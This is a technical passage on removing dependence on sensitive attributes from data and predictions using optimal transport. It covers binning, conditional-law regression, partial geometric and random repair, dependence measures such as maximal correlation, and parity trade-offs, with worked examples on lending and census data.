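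A narrower window reduces this error but contains fewer records. If Z is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the window holds about nh records. With more than four features, the raw sampling error is of order (nh)^(−1/d). Ignoring constants, the two errors are equal when h is about n^(−1/(d+1)), and the total error has the same order. With p continuous sensitive attributes, the exponent becomes −1/(d + p).

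Each continuous sensitive attribute makes the conditional laws about as hard to estimate as one more feature would. With five features and one such attribute, halving the error takes 64 times as many records, compared with 32 times without the attribute. This is a rough calculation for the conditional laws, and the error in the maps may shrink at a different rate.

### Binning

The simplest approach is to divide Z into intervals and treat each interval as a group. According to Johndrow and Lum, Adler and colleagues handled continuous attributes this way.

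Let Z be uniform on [0, 1], and let X be 10Z plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. Z contributes 100/12 = 8.33 to the variance of X. With five equal bins, the maps shift every bin to the same center, which reduces the contribution of Z by 96%, to 0.33. The trend inside each bin remains, so the mean repaired value rises from 4 to 6 across each bin and drops back to 4 at the next edge. A lender who approves everyone with a repaired value above 6 would approve 50% of people just below an edge and 2% of people just above it. The original data had no such jump between people with nearly the same value of Z.

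Narrower bins weaken the trend but make the estimated mean of each bin less accurate. The table shows how much the mean repaired value of new records varies with Z, measured as a variance, when the maps are fitted on 1,000 records.

| Bins | Records per bin | Due to the trend inside bins | Due to errors in the bin means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
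| 25 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

About 25 bins is best here. The best number depends on how steep the trend is and how large the noise is, so it can differ between features.

Fitting a line inside each bin removes most of the remaining trend. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) did this in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* to measure how important each feature in a data set is. This required removing information about each feature from all the others, so each feature served as Z in turn. In data on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients, they sorted the patients by one gene, divided them into bins of 150, and ran a linear regression in each bin. They then trained a random forest to predict that gene from the other 49. Before the repair, the forest explained more than 20% of the variance for most genes and more than 40% for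 many. After the repair, it explained none of the variance for any of the 50 genes. A single linear regression without bins left much of the dependence in place.

Both methods failed on a second data set, which has 29 variables describing 643 river catchments. Bins of 30 records worked better there than bins of 150.

The forest's failure to predict the genes is weaker evidence than it seems. With four bins and an evenly spread Z, a record's position inside its bin accounts for only 1/16 of the variance of Z. So even if the repaired data revealed every record's exact position in its bin, a forest that couldn't tell the bins apart would explain at most about 6% of the variance. In the five-bin example, the repaired value explains about 1% of the variance of Z, but Z explains 25% of the variance of the repaired value. An analyst should therefore also predict the repaired features from Z.

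### Modeling the conditional distribution

An analyst can use regression to estimate the conditional distribution function F(x | z) as F̂(x | z), rather than cutting Z into bins, and then match ranks as usual. The chain for several features works the same way.

The accuracy of F̂ directly limits the leftover dependence, as it did for one-dimensional predictions. If F̂ is off by at most ε for all x and z, the approval rates at any two ages differ by at most 2ε. (This assumes a continuous feature.)

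A parametric regression uses all the records to estimate the same few parameters, so it can handle a value of z that occurs only once, or never. Johndrow and Lum found such models more successful than nonparametric ones on the Broward County data. But if the model has the wrong form, the dependence on z that it leaves in the data doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Kernel regression assumes no particular shape. It estimates F(x | z) as the weighted share of records with values up to x, giving more weight to records with similar z. This avoids jumps at bin edges, but kernel width involves the same trade-off as bin width. The estimate can also be biased at the ends of the range. Suppose we give equal weight to all records within 0.1 of z in the example above. At z = 0 this window contains only older people, so it overestimates the mean by 0.5. As a result, only 31% of the youngest people end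 up above the median of the common law, instead of 50%. Fitting a local line instead of a local average largely fixes this.

Quantile regression estimates the value at each rank as a function of z, for example one line for the 10th percentile and another for the 20th. Lines fitted separately can cross, in which case the analyst has to put them back in order before matching ranks. Lipnick and colleagues mention vector quantile regression, a version for several features in which the user fixes the target distribution in advance and the transformation is linear.

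The most common shortcut is to subtract an estimate of the conditional mean and keep the residuals. This is exact if the conditional law shifts with z without changing shape. This holds when the features and Z are jointly normal, and *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) shows that the barycenter problem then reduces to linear regression and correlation.

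In other cases the shortcut can do nothing at all. Lipnick and colleagues give the example

X = Z W³,

with Z uniform on [0.25, 1] and W independent of it and uniform on [−1, 1]. The mean of X is zero at every z, so the residuals equal the original data. But X varies four times as much at z = 1 as at z = 0.25. A lender who approves everyone above 0.3 would approve 17% of people at z = 1 and nobody at z = 0.25. The optimal map to the barycenter, T(x, z) = 0.625 x/z, removes the difference completely.

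### Learning one map with test functions

Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded function of one is uncorrelated with every bounded function of the other. Lipnick and colleagues turn this fact into an algorithm that handles several features and any mix of continuous and discrete attributes. They choose a family of test functions f(z) and another family g(y), usually smooth bumps centered at different points. Then they

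1. set each record's new value yᵢ equal to its old value xᵢ,
2. find the f and g in the two families whose values f(zᵢ) and g(yᵢ) are most strongly correlated,
3. move every yᵢ slightly, in the direction that lowers the average squared move plus a penalty on that correlation, and
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pair of functions has a correlation above 0.2/√n.

Step 2 is quick because the largest correlation is the largest singular value of a matrix whose size doesn't depend on n. In practice the method penalizes several pairs at once, because reducing the largest correlation soon brings it level with the next ones. The running time of each step grows in proportion to the number of records. An earlier version centered a bump on every record, so its running time grew at least as fast as the square of that number.

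The family of functions f must not be too rich. Suppose it includes, for every record i, the function that equals 1 at zᵢ and 0 at all other sampled values, minus its mean. This function is uncorrelated with g(y) = y only if

yᵢ = ȳ.

Imposing the condition for every record moves all the records to one point, which is the collapse again. The width of the bumps in z therefore matters in the same way as the width of a bin. Tabak and colleagues give the same warning about their earlier method, which maps one conditional distribution onto another at every z. For example, it can map the health of untreated patients onto that of treated patients with the same age and weight.

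Lipnick and colleagues removed the day of the year and the hour of the day, both continuous, from hourly temperature readings taken in Ithaca, New York, from 2007 to 2023. The variance fell from 113.7 to 24.7. To remove the slower weather patterns, they then also removed time itself, using bumps about 30 days and 3 days wide, and the variance fell to 17.1. Much narrower bumps would have removed nearly all the variation, because each hour occurs only once.

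If the family of functions g is too small, some dependence remains. With linear functions, the algorithm removes only the conditional mean, and with quadratic functions it also removes differences in covariance. Lipnick and colleagues tested this on 1,500 records drawn from a mixture of two bell curves whose centers and spreads changed with z. They used the fitted maps in reverse to reconstruct the conditional law and measured its mismatch with the true law by relative entropy. The finer functions in the table are narrower bumps, which they added in successive runs.

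| Features | Value of z | Linear and quadratic functions | With finer functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| One | −1 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Two | 0.5 | 2.62 | 1.72 |
| Two | −1 | 2.56 | 1.40 |

With two features, the finer functions helped much less, and a large mismatch remained. The experiment measures how well the maps reconstruct the original laws, not how much dependence is left.

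The stopping rule also makes the fitted sample look more independent than truly independent data would. If two variables are independent, the sample correlation between a given function of one and a given function of the other has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.026 for 1,500 records. The algorithm continues until even the largest correlation is below 0.005, so the correlations in the fitted sample don't show whether the map works for new people.

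Lipnick and colleagues cite a result that a kernel version of their dependence measure converges to its true value at the rate 1/√n. Neither they nor Tabak and colleagues give a convergence rate for the map or bound the dependence that remains in new records. *The hierarchical barycenter* (2025) extends the approach to structured attributes and to unobserved attributes.

There is also little evidence from data about people. Lipnick and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, weather data and ocean temperatures. Montesuma's comparison of solvers on fairness data used only discrete groups.

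### Penalizing a model's scores

Another option is to leave the features alone and train the model with a penalty for dependence between its scores and Z. Like repairing predictions, this avoids the problem of dimension. However, the penalty affects only that model, so anyone who trains a new one on the same data has to apply it again.

Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) base the penalty in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* on the maximal correlation. This is the highest correlation that two variables A and B can reach after any transformation of each:

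ρ*(A, B) = sup over f and g of corr(f(A), g(B)).

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation ρ* between two variables is the highest correlation achievable between a function f of one and a function g of the other. It is 0 only if the variables are independent, and 1 if some non-constant function of one equals a function of the other. Grari and colleagues propose two ways to reduce it. In the first, a neural network estimates the χ² divergence between the variables' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, which is an upper bound on ρ*². In the second, other neural networks learn the f and g that maximize the correlation, while the model learns to minimize it.

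The upper bound on ρ*² is close to the true value only when the dependence is weak. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the maximal correlation ρ* is |ρ|, and the bound, the χ² divergence, is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). If ρ = 0.2, the bound is 0.042 and the true value of ρ*² is 0.040. If ρ = 0.9, the bound is 4.3 and the true value is 0.81.

*Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) uses optimal transport for the penalty. It treats each person's score as an amount of mass located at that person's features. The penalty is the lowest cost of moving this mass so that the scores become fair, where the cost is lower between people with similar features. For a continuous Z, scores count as fair if they have zero covariance with Z. Buyl and De Bie acknowledge that non-linear dependence "can remain undetected". For example, if Z is uniform on [0, 1], a score of 4(Z − ½)² counts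 as fair, although Z determines it completely. The method allows several constraints at once, so one could also require zero covariance with Z² or with membership in certain ranges of Z, and each added constraint would rule out one more kind of dependence.

*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) argues that making all the features independent of Z may destroy more useful information than a particular prediction task requires. It therefore designs the transformation around the task, which must be known in advance.

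### Measuring leftover dependence

In the five-bin example, the plain correlation between the repaired feature and Z is only 0.10. The feature's correlation with f(Z), the position of Z within its bin, is 0.50, so the maximal correlation is at least 0.50.

The maximal correlation is difficult to estimate from a sample. If every zᵢ is different, we can choose f so that f(zᵢ) = xᵢ for every record, which makes the sample correlation 1 even if the variables are independent. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) discuss this problem in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, and *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) also warns that the measure can be unreliable when Z takes many values.

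Every practical estimator therefore restricts f and g in some way. Giuliani and Lombardi criticize three earlier estimators. One based on random sine functions can give a different answer each time it runs. One based on neural networks has the same problem and overfits easily. The third combines density estimates with an upper bound, which makes its errors hard to interpret. Giuliani and Lombardi use polynomials instead and find that a degree of about three is enough on three benchmark data sets.

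However, a low-degree polynomial can't fit the sawtooth pattern that binning leaves. In the five-bin example, the best cubic polynomial in z has a correlation of only 0.18 with the repaired value. To detect the pattern, the test functions must vary over distances shorter than the width of a bin.

*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) lists several other measures for continuous attributes, including distance correlation and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The latter uses kernels to compare how similar two records are in z with how similar they are in their repaired features. With standard kernels, it is zero only when z and the repaired features are independent. But the analyst has to choose a bandwidth, which sets how close two values must be to count as similar. If the bandwidth is much wider than the bins, the sawtooth adds almost nothing to the measure,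 so sampling noise can hide it.

Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of X̃ and Z is from independence, in relative entropy. Tabak and colleagues use a formula for relative entropy that, applied here, gives a lower bound for any function g:

I(X̃; Z) ≥ E g(X̃, Z) − log E exp(g(X̃, Z′)),

where Z′ has the same law as Z but is independent of X̃. An analyst can fit g on some records and estimate the right side on others. If the result is close to zero, the dependence may be weak, or g may be a poor choice.

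An upper bound on I would be more useful. By Pinsker's inequality, the approval rate at a given z differs from the overall rate by at most √(I/2) on average over z, whatever rule the lender applies to X̃. With I = 0.02, the average difference would be at most 10 percentage points. But the formula gives only lower bounds on I, so we can't use it to show that the differences are this small.

Xu and Strohmer measure disparity by the average W2 distance between the conditional laws at two randomly chosen values of z. This measure is also zero only under independence, and it has the same units as the feature. In the example, using five bins reduces it from 3.33 to 0.67. To compute it from a sample, the analyst must estimate the conditional laws, and so must again decide how widely to pool across values of z.

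Shuffling the values of Z among held-out records shows how large the chosen measure would be by chance. If the measure is no larger on the real data than on most of the shuffled copies, the test has found no dependence of the kind the measure can detect. An analyst who instead compares approval rates across age bands needs bands narrower than the bins used for the repair, because averaging over a whole bin hides the trend inside it.

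### Several attributes and very small groups

Combining several discrete attributes creates the same shortage of data as a single continuous one. If a sample of 10,000 people covers 50 ages, two sexes and five racial groups, each of the 500 combinations has 20 people on average. Adding ten income bands reduces that average to two people in each of 5,000 combinations. Matching ranks within pairs would keep only 32% of the variance of a feature that needed no repair. Johndrow and Lum likewise explain that Feldman and colleagues' method suits neither continuous attributes nor very small groups, because it relies on each group's own quantiles.

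*EquiPy* (2025), a Python package, enforces parity for several attributes one after another. It requires every attribute to be discrete, so an analyst would first have to bin a continuous attribute such as age.

Regression can pool information across combinations, but its form determines which dependence remains. Suppose there are equally many men and women, and the mean of a feature is 10z for men and 0 for women, where z is again uniform on [0, 1]. A model that adds one effect for age and one for sex fits these means as well as it can with 5z + 2.5 for men and 5z − 2.5 for women. After subtracting the fitted values, the average is zero at every age and for each sex. But the means of the four extreme groups are still different:

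| | Youngest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Women | +2.5 | −2.5 |

Lipnick and colleagues warn that their algorithm also leaves this kind of dependence if each test function f uses only one attribute. Including test functions that use both age and sex fixes this, but every added combination requires more data.

Unordered categories such as race have no natural distance |z − z′|, so the analyst has to decide what a small group shares with the others. For a group of 12 people, the analyst could estimate only the group's own mean and take the shape of the distribution from everyone else. This greatly reduces the sampling error. But if the group's values are more spread out than other people's, some dependence on the attribute remains, and a dozen held-out records would rarely be enough to detect it.

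## Removing only part of the dependence

Full repair can cost more accuracy than an analyst wants to give up, and a threshold like the 80% rule doesn't require exact parity anyway. Partial repair stops short of the common law. Write t for the amount of repair, from 0 for none to 1 for full repair. There are two simple ways to choose a value in between:

- Geometric repair moves every record a fraction t of the way to its target. The new value is (1 − t)X + tT_Z(X).
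- Random repair moves a record all the way to T_Z(X) with probability t, and otherwise leaves it at X.

Feldman and colleagues proposed geometric repair, and del Barrio and colleagues proposed random repair as an alternative. For a person with a score of 80 and a target of 72, geometric repair at t = 0.5 gives 76, while random repair gives either 72 or 80.

Geometric repair multiplies the average squared move of full repair by t², while random repair multiplies it by t. At t = 1/2, geometric repair needs a quarter of the full amount and random repair needs half. Geometric repair also keeps the order within each group, which random repair can reverse. In the earlier table of test scores, a person in group B with a score of 40 has a target of 45. If that person moves and a group member with 44 doesn't, the lower scorer ends up ahead.

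### The best trade for predictions

For predictions of a number, geometric repair gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and parity, under suitable measures of both. Xu and Strohmer measure the loss of accuracy by L, the root mean squared distance between a prediction f and the best unconstrained prediction m. The mean squared error of f exceeds that of m by L². They measure the remaining inequality by the Wasserstein disparity D, the root mean square of the W2 distance between the distributions of predictions at two randomly drawn values of Z.

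Let V² be the cost of full parity, meaning the mean squared error that it adds. Every prediction then satisfies

L + D/√2 ≥ V.

For predictions of a single number, the proof takes three steps:

1. Getting from m to f takes a root mean squared move of L.
2. We can then move f's group laws to their own barycenter. The squared cost is D²/2, because the average squared distance between two randomly drawn groups is twice the average squared distance to the barycenter.
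3. The result satisfies parity, so its root mean squared distance from m is at least V. By the triangle inequality, that distance is also at most L + D/√2.

Applying geometric repair to the predictions m gives

L = tV and D = √2 (1 − t)V,

so L + D/√2 is exactly V, and no other prediction with the same disparity has a smaller error. An analyst who can tolerate a disparity of d should choose t = 1 − d/(√2 V).

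In the earlier example, the two groups are equally large and their predictions have the same shape, with means of 50 and 60, so V = 5.

| Amount of repair t | Group means | Added squared error | Disparity D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 60 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 51.25 and 58.75 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 and 57.5 | 6.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 53.75 and 56.25 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 55 and 55 | 25 | 0 |

Halfway through the repair (t = 0.5), the gap between the groups has shrunk from 10 to 5, and the added error is 6.25, compared with 25 for full repair. Removing the second half of the gap adds three times as much error as removing the first. Random repair at t = 0.5 would add 12.5.

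D is smaller than the gap between the groups because half of the random draws pick the same group twice. D also gives little weight to small groups. If one group made up 5% of the population, a gap of 10 would count as a disparity of 3.1.

Xu and Strohmer also state the theorem for predictions with several components, but it can fail for these when there are three or more groups. Suppose each of three equally large groups has two possible predictions in the plane, opposite each other at distance 1 from the origin, and the three groups' lines are 60° apart. Any two groups are at W2 distance 1, so D/√2 is 0.58. But no way of matching the three groups is optimal for all three pairs at once, so V is 0.75. With no repair L is 0, and the inequality would require 0.58 ≥ 0.75, which is false. (Spreading each point out slightly gives the groups densities, and the inequality still fails.) The proof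 relies on an analogy with points in ordinary space, where a fixed relation holds between distances to an average and distances between pairs. The inequality still holds for two groups and for predictions of a single number.

The theorem also doesn't cover repaired features. Partially repairing the features changes what a model can learn from them, so its predictions may not follow the straight path from m to the barycenter. Xu and Strohmer therefore only estimate the best trade-off in this case, by moving the features and training labels the same fraction t along their affine maps.

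### Close distributions can still reveal the group

Two groups can still be distinguishable when the W2 distance between them is small, and del Barrio and colleagues object to geometric repair for this reason. Suppose a feature is uniform on [2, 3] in one group and on [−3, −2] in the other, and the groups are equally large. The barycenter is uniform on [−½, ½]. Geometric repair at t = 0.8 moves the groups to [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. This reduces the W2 distance between them from 5 to 1, but the sign of the repaired value still identifies everyone's group. A lender who approves everyone above 0 would approve all of one group and none of the other, just as before the repair.

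In this example the total variation distance, which determines how well anyone can guess the group, is the smaller of 1 and 5(1 − t). It stays at 1 until t exceeds 0.8. If the groups started at [10, 11] and [−11, −10], it would stay at 1 until t exceeded 0.95.

Random repair lowers the total variation distance from the start. After it, group z has the law

(1 − t)μ_z + tν.

The part tν is the same for both groups and cancels when we compare them, so the total variation distance is exactly 1 − t times its original value. The distance is therefore at most 1 − t, the bound del Barrio and colleagues prove. The table compares the two methods for this example and for bell curves with equal spreads.

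| Groups | No repair | Geometric, t = 0.5 | Random, t = 0.5 | Geometric, t = 0.8 | Random, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, means 1 standard deviation apart | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Bell curves, means 4 standard deviations apart | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Uniform on [2, 3] and [−3, −2] | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

When the groups overlap a lot, the two methods hide the sensitive attribute about equally well, and geometric repair moves the data less. The objection matters more when the groups are far apart, which is more likely with many features because small differences in each can add up to a large one.

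Random repair does nothing to protect the records it leaves unchanged. In the uniform example with t = 0.8, a fifth of each group keeps its original values, and anyone who sees a value between 2 and 3 knows that person's group for certain. The other four fifths are perfectly hidden. The best guesser's balanced error of 40% is an average over the exposed and the hidden people. A lender who approves everyone above 1 would approve 20% of one group and nobody in the other. When the original laws overlap with the common law, moved records that land on the same values as unchanged ones partly hide them.

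### Partial repair of the Adult data

Del Barrio and colleagues also tried both methods on their 2,500 test records from the Adult data, averaging random repair over 100 runs. For each method they looked for the amount of repair at which the confidence interval for the disparate impact ratio reached 0.8.

| Model | Repair | Amount needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | | 20.6% |
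| | Random | 0.3 | 20.7% |
| | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% |
| | Full (procedure B) | | 20.8% |
| Random forest | None | | 16.8% |
| | Random | 0.5 | 19.3% |
| | Geometric | 0.5 | 20.8% |
| | Full (procedure B) | | 20.5% |

Random repair had the lower error with both models, but geometric repair gave the higher ratio for the forest when the amount of repair was large.

The 0.8 reached here is probably the upper end of the confidence interval, which del Barrio and colleagues use as the level of disparate impact elsewhere in the paper. If so, the estimated ratio was still below 0.8, although the data could no longer show that the true ratio was.

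Geometric repair left more disparity than full repair by procedure B, which splits records into copies, and it also had a higher error. The higher error may be because geometric repair moved each record toward a single averaged target, as in procedure A, which also had higher errors than B. If so, the table compares two ways of handling samples as well as geometric and random repair.

For a classifier trained beforehand, the error under random repair should lie on a straight line:

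error at t = (1 − t) × error without repair + t × error after full repair.

The logistic regression fits this formula. For the forest, the formula predicts an error of 18.6% at t = 0.5, but the reported error is 19.3%. The copies may cause the difference, because moved records would outweigh untouched ones if each copy counted as a full row.

Compared with full repair, stopping early avoided only about 2 errors among the 2,500 records with logistic regression, but about 30 with the forest.

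### A tolerance for every pair of groups

An analyst can limit the gap between groups instead of choosing t, and look for the most accurate predictions within that limit. Wang and colleagues developed this approach, which requires the Wasserstein distance between the predictions of any two groups to be at most a tolerance ε. This protects a small group as much as a large one, unlike a limit on Xu and Strohmer's average.

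Three distances can measure the difference between groups, each by comparing people at the same rank in their own groups. W1 is the average absolute gap over all ranks, W2 is the root mean squared gap, and W∞ is the largest gap. For example, a W∞ tolerance of $1,000 means that the predicted salaries of two people at the same rank in different groups differ by at most $1,000.

For two groups and squared error, the best predictions have an explicit form. Let Δ*(u) be the gap between the groups' original predictions at rank u, and Δ(u) the gap after the adjustment. It is best to leave the weighted average of the two predictions at each rank unchanged, because changing it adds error without reducing the gap. The added mean squared error is then

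λ₀λ₁ ∫₀¹ (Δ*(u) − Δ(u))² du.

The problem is now to find the gap curve closest to the original one that respects the limit. Each distance leads to a different rule:

- With a W1 limit, subtract the same amount from the size of every gap, and set gaps smaller than that amount to zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- With a W2 limit, shrink every gap by the same factor.
- With a W∞ limit, clip every gap larger than ε to ε and leave the others alone.

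Suppose the predicted salaries of two equally large groups differ by 2, 4, 8 and 14 thousand dollars at four ranks. The table shows what remains when the analyst halves each distance.

| | Original gap | W1 limit | W2 limit | W∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rank | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Highest | 14 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Added squared error | 0 | 3.25 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

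The W1 limit leaves most of the largest gap in place, and the W∞ limit leaves the small gaps untouched. The added errors aren't directly comparable, because halving one distance isn't equivalent to halving another. The W2 rule is geometric repair with t = 1 − ε/W2, where W2 is the original distance between the groups. So for two groups, Wang and colleagues' answer matches Xu and Strohmer's.

With more groups there is generally no such formula, so Wang and colleagues compute the adjustment numerically. The predictions for small groups then tend to move the most. In a simulation with three groups that made up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's when the tolerance was half the original gap.

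Their other simulations support the idea that removing the first half of the gap adds less error than removing the second. With two groups and a W2 tolerance of half the original distance, the adjustment removed almost half of the gap in new data and added about a quarter as much error as exact parity, close to the theoretical t². In another simulation, most of the gap was in the upper tail, and clipping left about 62% of the ranks unchanged.

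The pattern was weaker in classification. In one simulated data set, exact parity on the calibration data lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.2%. A looser tolerance reduced the largest gap in the log-odds by 35% in new data and lowered accuracy to 74.6%. The clipping rule is optimal for squared error but not for classification, so a different rule might lose less accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 adults in California, using census survey data from 2018. The average gap between White and non-White adults at the same rank was 0.19, or roughly 20% of income. Exact parity on the calibration data removed more than 90% of this gap in new data and reduced the explained variance only from 58.2% to 57.4%. Allowing a gap of up to about half the original recovered about 61% of that loss. The gain of about half a percentage point is a weak reason to leave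 half of the gap in place.

A second analysis compared White, Black and Asian adults. About three quarters of the sample was White, yet the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. An analyst who compared each group only with the majority would have missed that gap.

The objection about identification also applies to these tolerances. Predictions that are uniform on [0, 1] in one group and on [−1, 0] in the other satisfy a tolerance of 1 for all three distances, although they reveal everyone's group. For decisions with a cutoff, a more direct approach is to limit the difference between each group's distribution function and the overall one, which bounds the difference in approval rates at every cutoff. Wang and colleagues list this approach among earlier work.

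### What the amount of repair assumes about bias

Zehlike and colleagues interpret the amount of repair, t, as an assumption about how much of the difference between groups in the data reflects bias. They distinguish a person's true properties, which nobody can observe, from the data recorded about them. At t = 0, the analyst assumes that the data are accurate, a view they call "what you see is what you get". At t = 1, the analyst assumes "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have the same true distribution and every recorded difference between them comes from discrimination or faulty measurement. At values in between, the analyst assumes that bias explains part of the difference.

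Increasing t also brings the groups closer to equality, but it can mean that similar people are treated less similarly. In the earlier table, a person in group A has 60 and a person in group B has 52. Full repair reverses their order, and geometric repair does so from about t = 0.47. An analyst who thinks bias explains a quarter of the gap would therefore keep the original order, while one who thinks it explains half would reverse it.

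Nobody observes the true properties, so the data can't determine t, and Zehlike and colleagues call the choice of t "deeply normative". Evidence can still favor one end of the range, as the research on drug use and arrests does for bail.

A belief about the size of the bias also doesn't determine how far each group should move. Suppose bias has lowered one group's mean from 55 to 50, while the other group's mean of 60 is accurate. Geometric repair with t = 0.5 gives means of 52.5 and 57.5. The gap of 5 is right, but both means are 2.5 too low. This doesn't matter if a college admits a fixed number of applicants by rank, but it does if an insurer uses the scores to set prices. Zehlike and colleagues allow a different t for each group, so setting t = 1 for the lower group and t = 0 for the other gives the correct means of 55 and 60. But if the accurate mean were 60 for both groups, no choice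 of t would raise the lower group's mean that far, because no group can move beyond the barycenter.

They suggest separate values of t mainly for groups that face several kinds of disadvantage at once, which could then receive more repair than others. But if such a group does better than the barycenter, a high t would pull its scores down. They therefore advise checking how each group performs in the raw scores before setting the values.

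An analyst can also set aside the question of bias and choose t to meet a legal threshold such as the 80% rule. The t required then depends on the decision being made. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with means of 50 and 60 and a standard deviation of 10. If a lender approves everyone above 60, t must be about 0.8 for the ratio of the groups' approval rates to reach 0.8. With a cutoff of 70, the same t gives a ratio of only 0.68, and the lender would need a t of almost 0.9 to reach 0.8.

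## Labels, new records and access to the attribute

Repair makes the features independent of Z but leaves the label Y unchanged. If a model receives only X̃, its predictions are still independent of Z, because they are a function of X̃. But a model that receives both X̃ and Z can restore the whole difference between the groups. Xu and Strohmer give the extreme case Y = kZ, where k is a constant. The best prediction from X̃ and Z is then kZ, however well the analyst repaired the features.

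They compare three requirements for a repaired data set (X̃, Ỹ), where Ỹ is a new version of the training label:

1. X̃ is independent of Z, as in ordinary repair.
2. In addition, E(Ỹ | X̃, Z), the best prediction of Ỹ from X̃ and Z together, is independent of Z. Xu and Strohmer choose this requirement.
3. The pair (X̃, Ỹ) is independent of Z.

The first requirement preserves the most information about Y, and the third preserves the least. The third suits a publisher who doesn't know which column later users will want to predict. Under it, Z adds nothing to a good prediction of Ỹ, but a model with access to Z could still ignore X̃ and return Z, which would violate parity. Xu and Strohmer's claim that the requirement guarantees parity even for poor models that use Z is therefore too strong. Only withholding Z ensures that no model uses it.

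### Transforming the labels

For a single numerical label, the method of Xu and Strohmer amounts to

Ỹ = m + (s/s_z)(Y − m_z).

Here m_z is the mean label in group z, and m is the overall mean. A linear regression of Y on X̃ within group z gives predictions with standard deviation s_z, and s is the weighted average of the s_z. With several labels, matrices replace the ratio, as they do in the affine maps for features.

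Suppose X̃ is standard normal, the groups are equally large, and

Y = 50 + 6X̃ + noise in group A,

Y = 60 + 10X̃ + noise in group B.

Then s = 8, and the expected new label is 55 + 8X̃ in both groups, so knowing Z no longer changes the prediction. A model trained on X̃ and the original labels would learn the same function, because it averages over the two groups. In this example, the new labels matter only for models that also receive Z.

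The transformation equalizes the groups' expected labels but not the whole distribution of their labels. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups, rescaling changes the standard deviation to 4 in A and 2.4 in B. For a person with X̃ = 0, the chance that the new label exceeds 60 is 10.6% in A and 1.9% in B. A model that predicts this chance from X̃ and Z would still treat the groups differently.

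Yes-or-no labels need an extra step, because the formula turns zeros and ones into other numbers. Suppose 30% of one group and 50% of the other have the label 1, and only the means need correcting. The labels become 0.1 and 1.1 in the first group, and −0.1 and 0.9 in the second. Xu and Strohmer then draw new labels at random, but their printed formula would use these four numbers as probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the lowest value across both groups and dividing by the overall range of 1.2 brings them into that range. On average, 41.7% of the new labels in each group are then 1.

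### Xu and Strohmer's experiments

For classification, Xu and Strohmer compared their method with two earlier ones that re-encode the data. They used logistic regression and random forests to predict high income in the Adult data and violent re-offending in the Broward County data. They measured disparity by how far the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates was from 1. Their method brought the disparity close to zero on both data sets while keeping a fairly high area under the curve. One of the earlier methods left more disparity and predicted less well. The other came close to the same trade-off, but its users couldn't choose how much disparity to accept.

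Simply deleting the sensitive column reduced disparity a lot on the Adult data, where the models used only age, years of education and sex, but it reduced disparity little on the Broward County data. In a test on US communities with 87 features and 11 labels, deleting race removed almost none of the disparity.

They also timed their method against the rank maps from *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, which correct a model's predictions. The table gives total times, in seconds, with linear regression.

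| Data | Training records | Rank maps on predictions | Affine maps on features and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 18,408 | 6,381 | 0.8 |
| US communities | 997 | 78 | 3.7 |

The difference in running time on the law student data is too large to come from the methods themselves. A rank map for one-dimensional predictions requires little more than sorting, which takes well under a second for 20,000 numbers, so the slow result probably comes from the code. Repairing the data has a more lasting advantage, because an analyst does it only once, whereas each new model needs its own correction.

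### Equal approval rates with unequal errors

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 500 would. The lender knows exactly who would repay, but must approve 65% of each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved | 650 | 650 |
| Would repay but refused | 150 of 800 (19%) | 0 of 500 |
| Would default but approved | 0 of 200 | 150 of 500 (30%) |

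Even if a lender knew exactly who would repay, parity would produce different errors in the two groups. Some people in A who would repay would be refused loans, and some people in B would get loans they can't repay.

This happens whenever the groups' repayment rates differ. Let b be the share of a group that would repay, r the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and d the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. The group's approval rate is

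b r + (1 − b) d = d + b (r − d).

If r and d are the same in both groups but b is not, the groups' overall approval rates can be equal only if r = d. The lender would then approve repayers and defaulters equally often, so its decisions would be unrelated to repayment.

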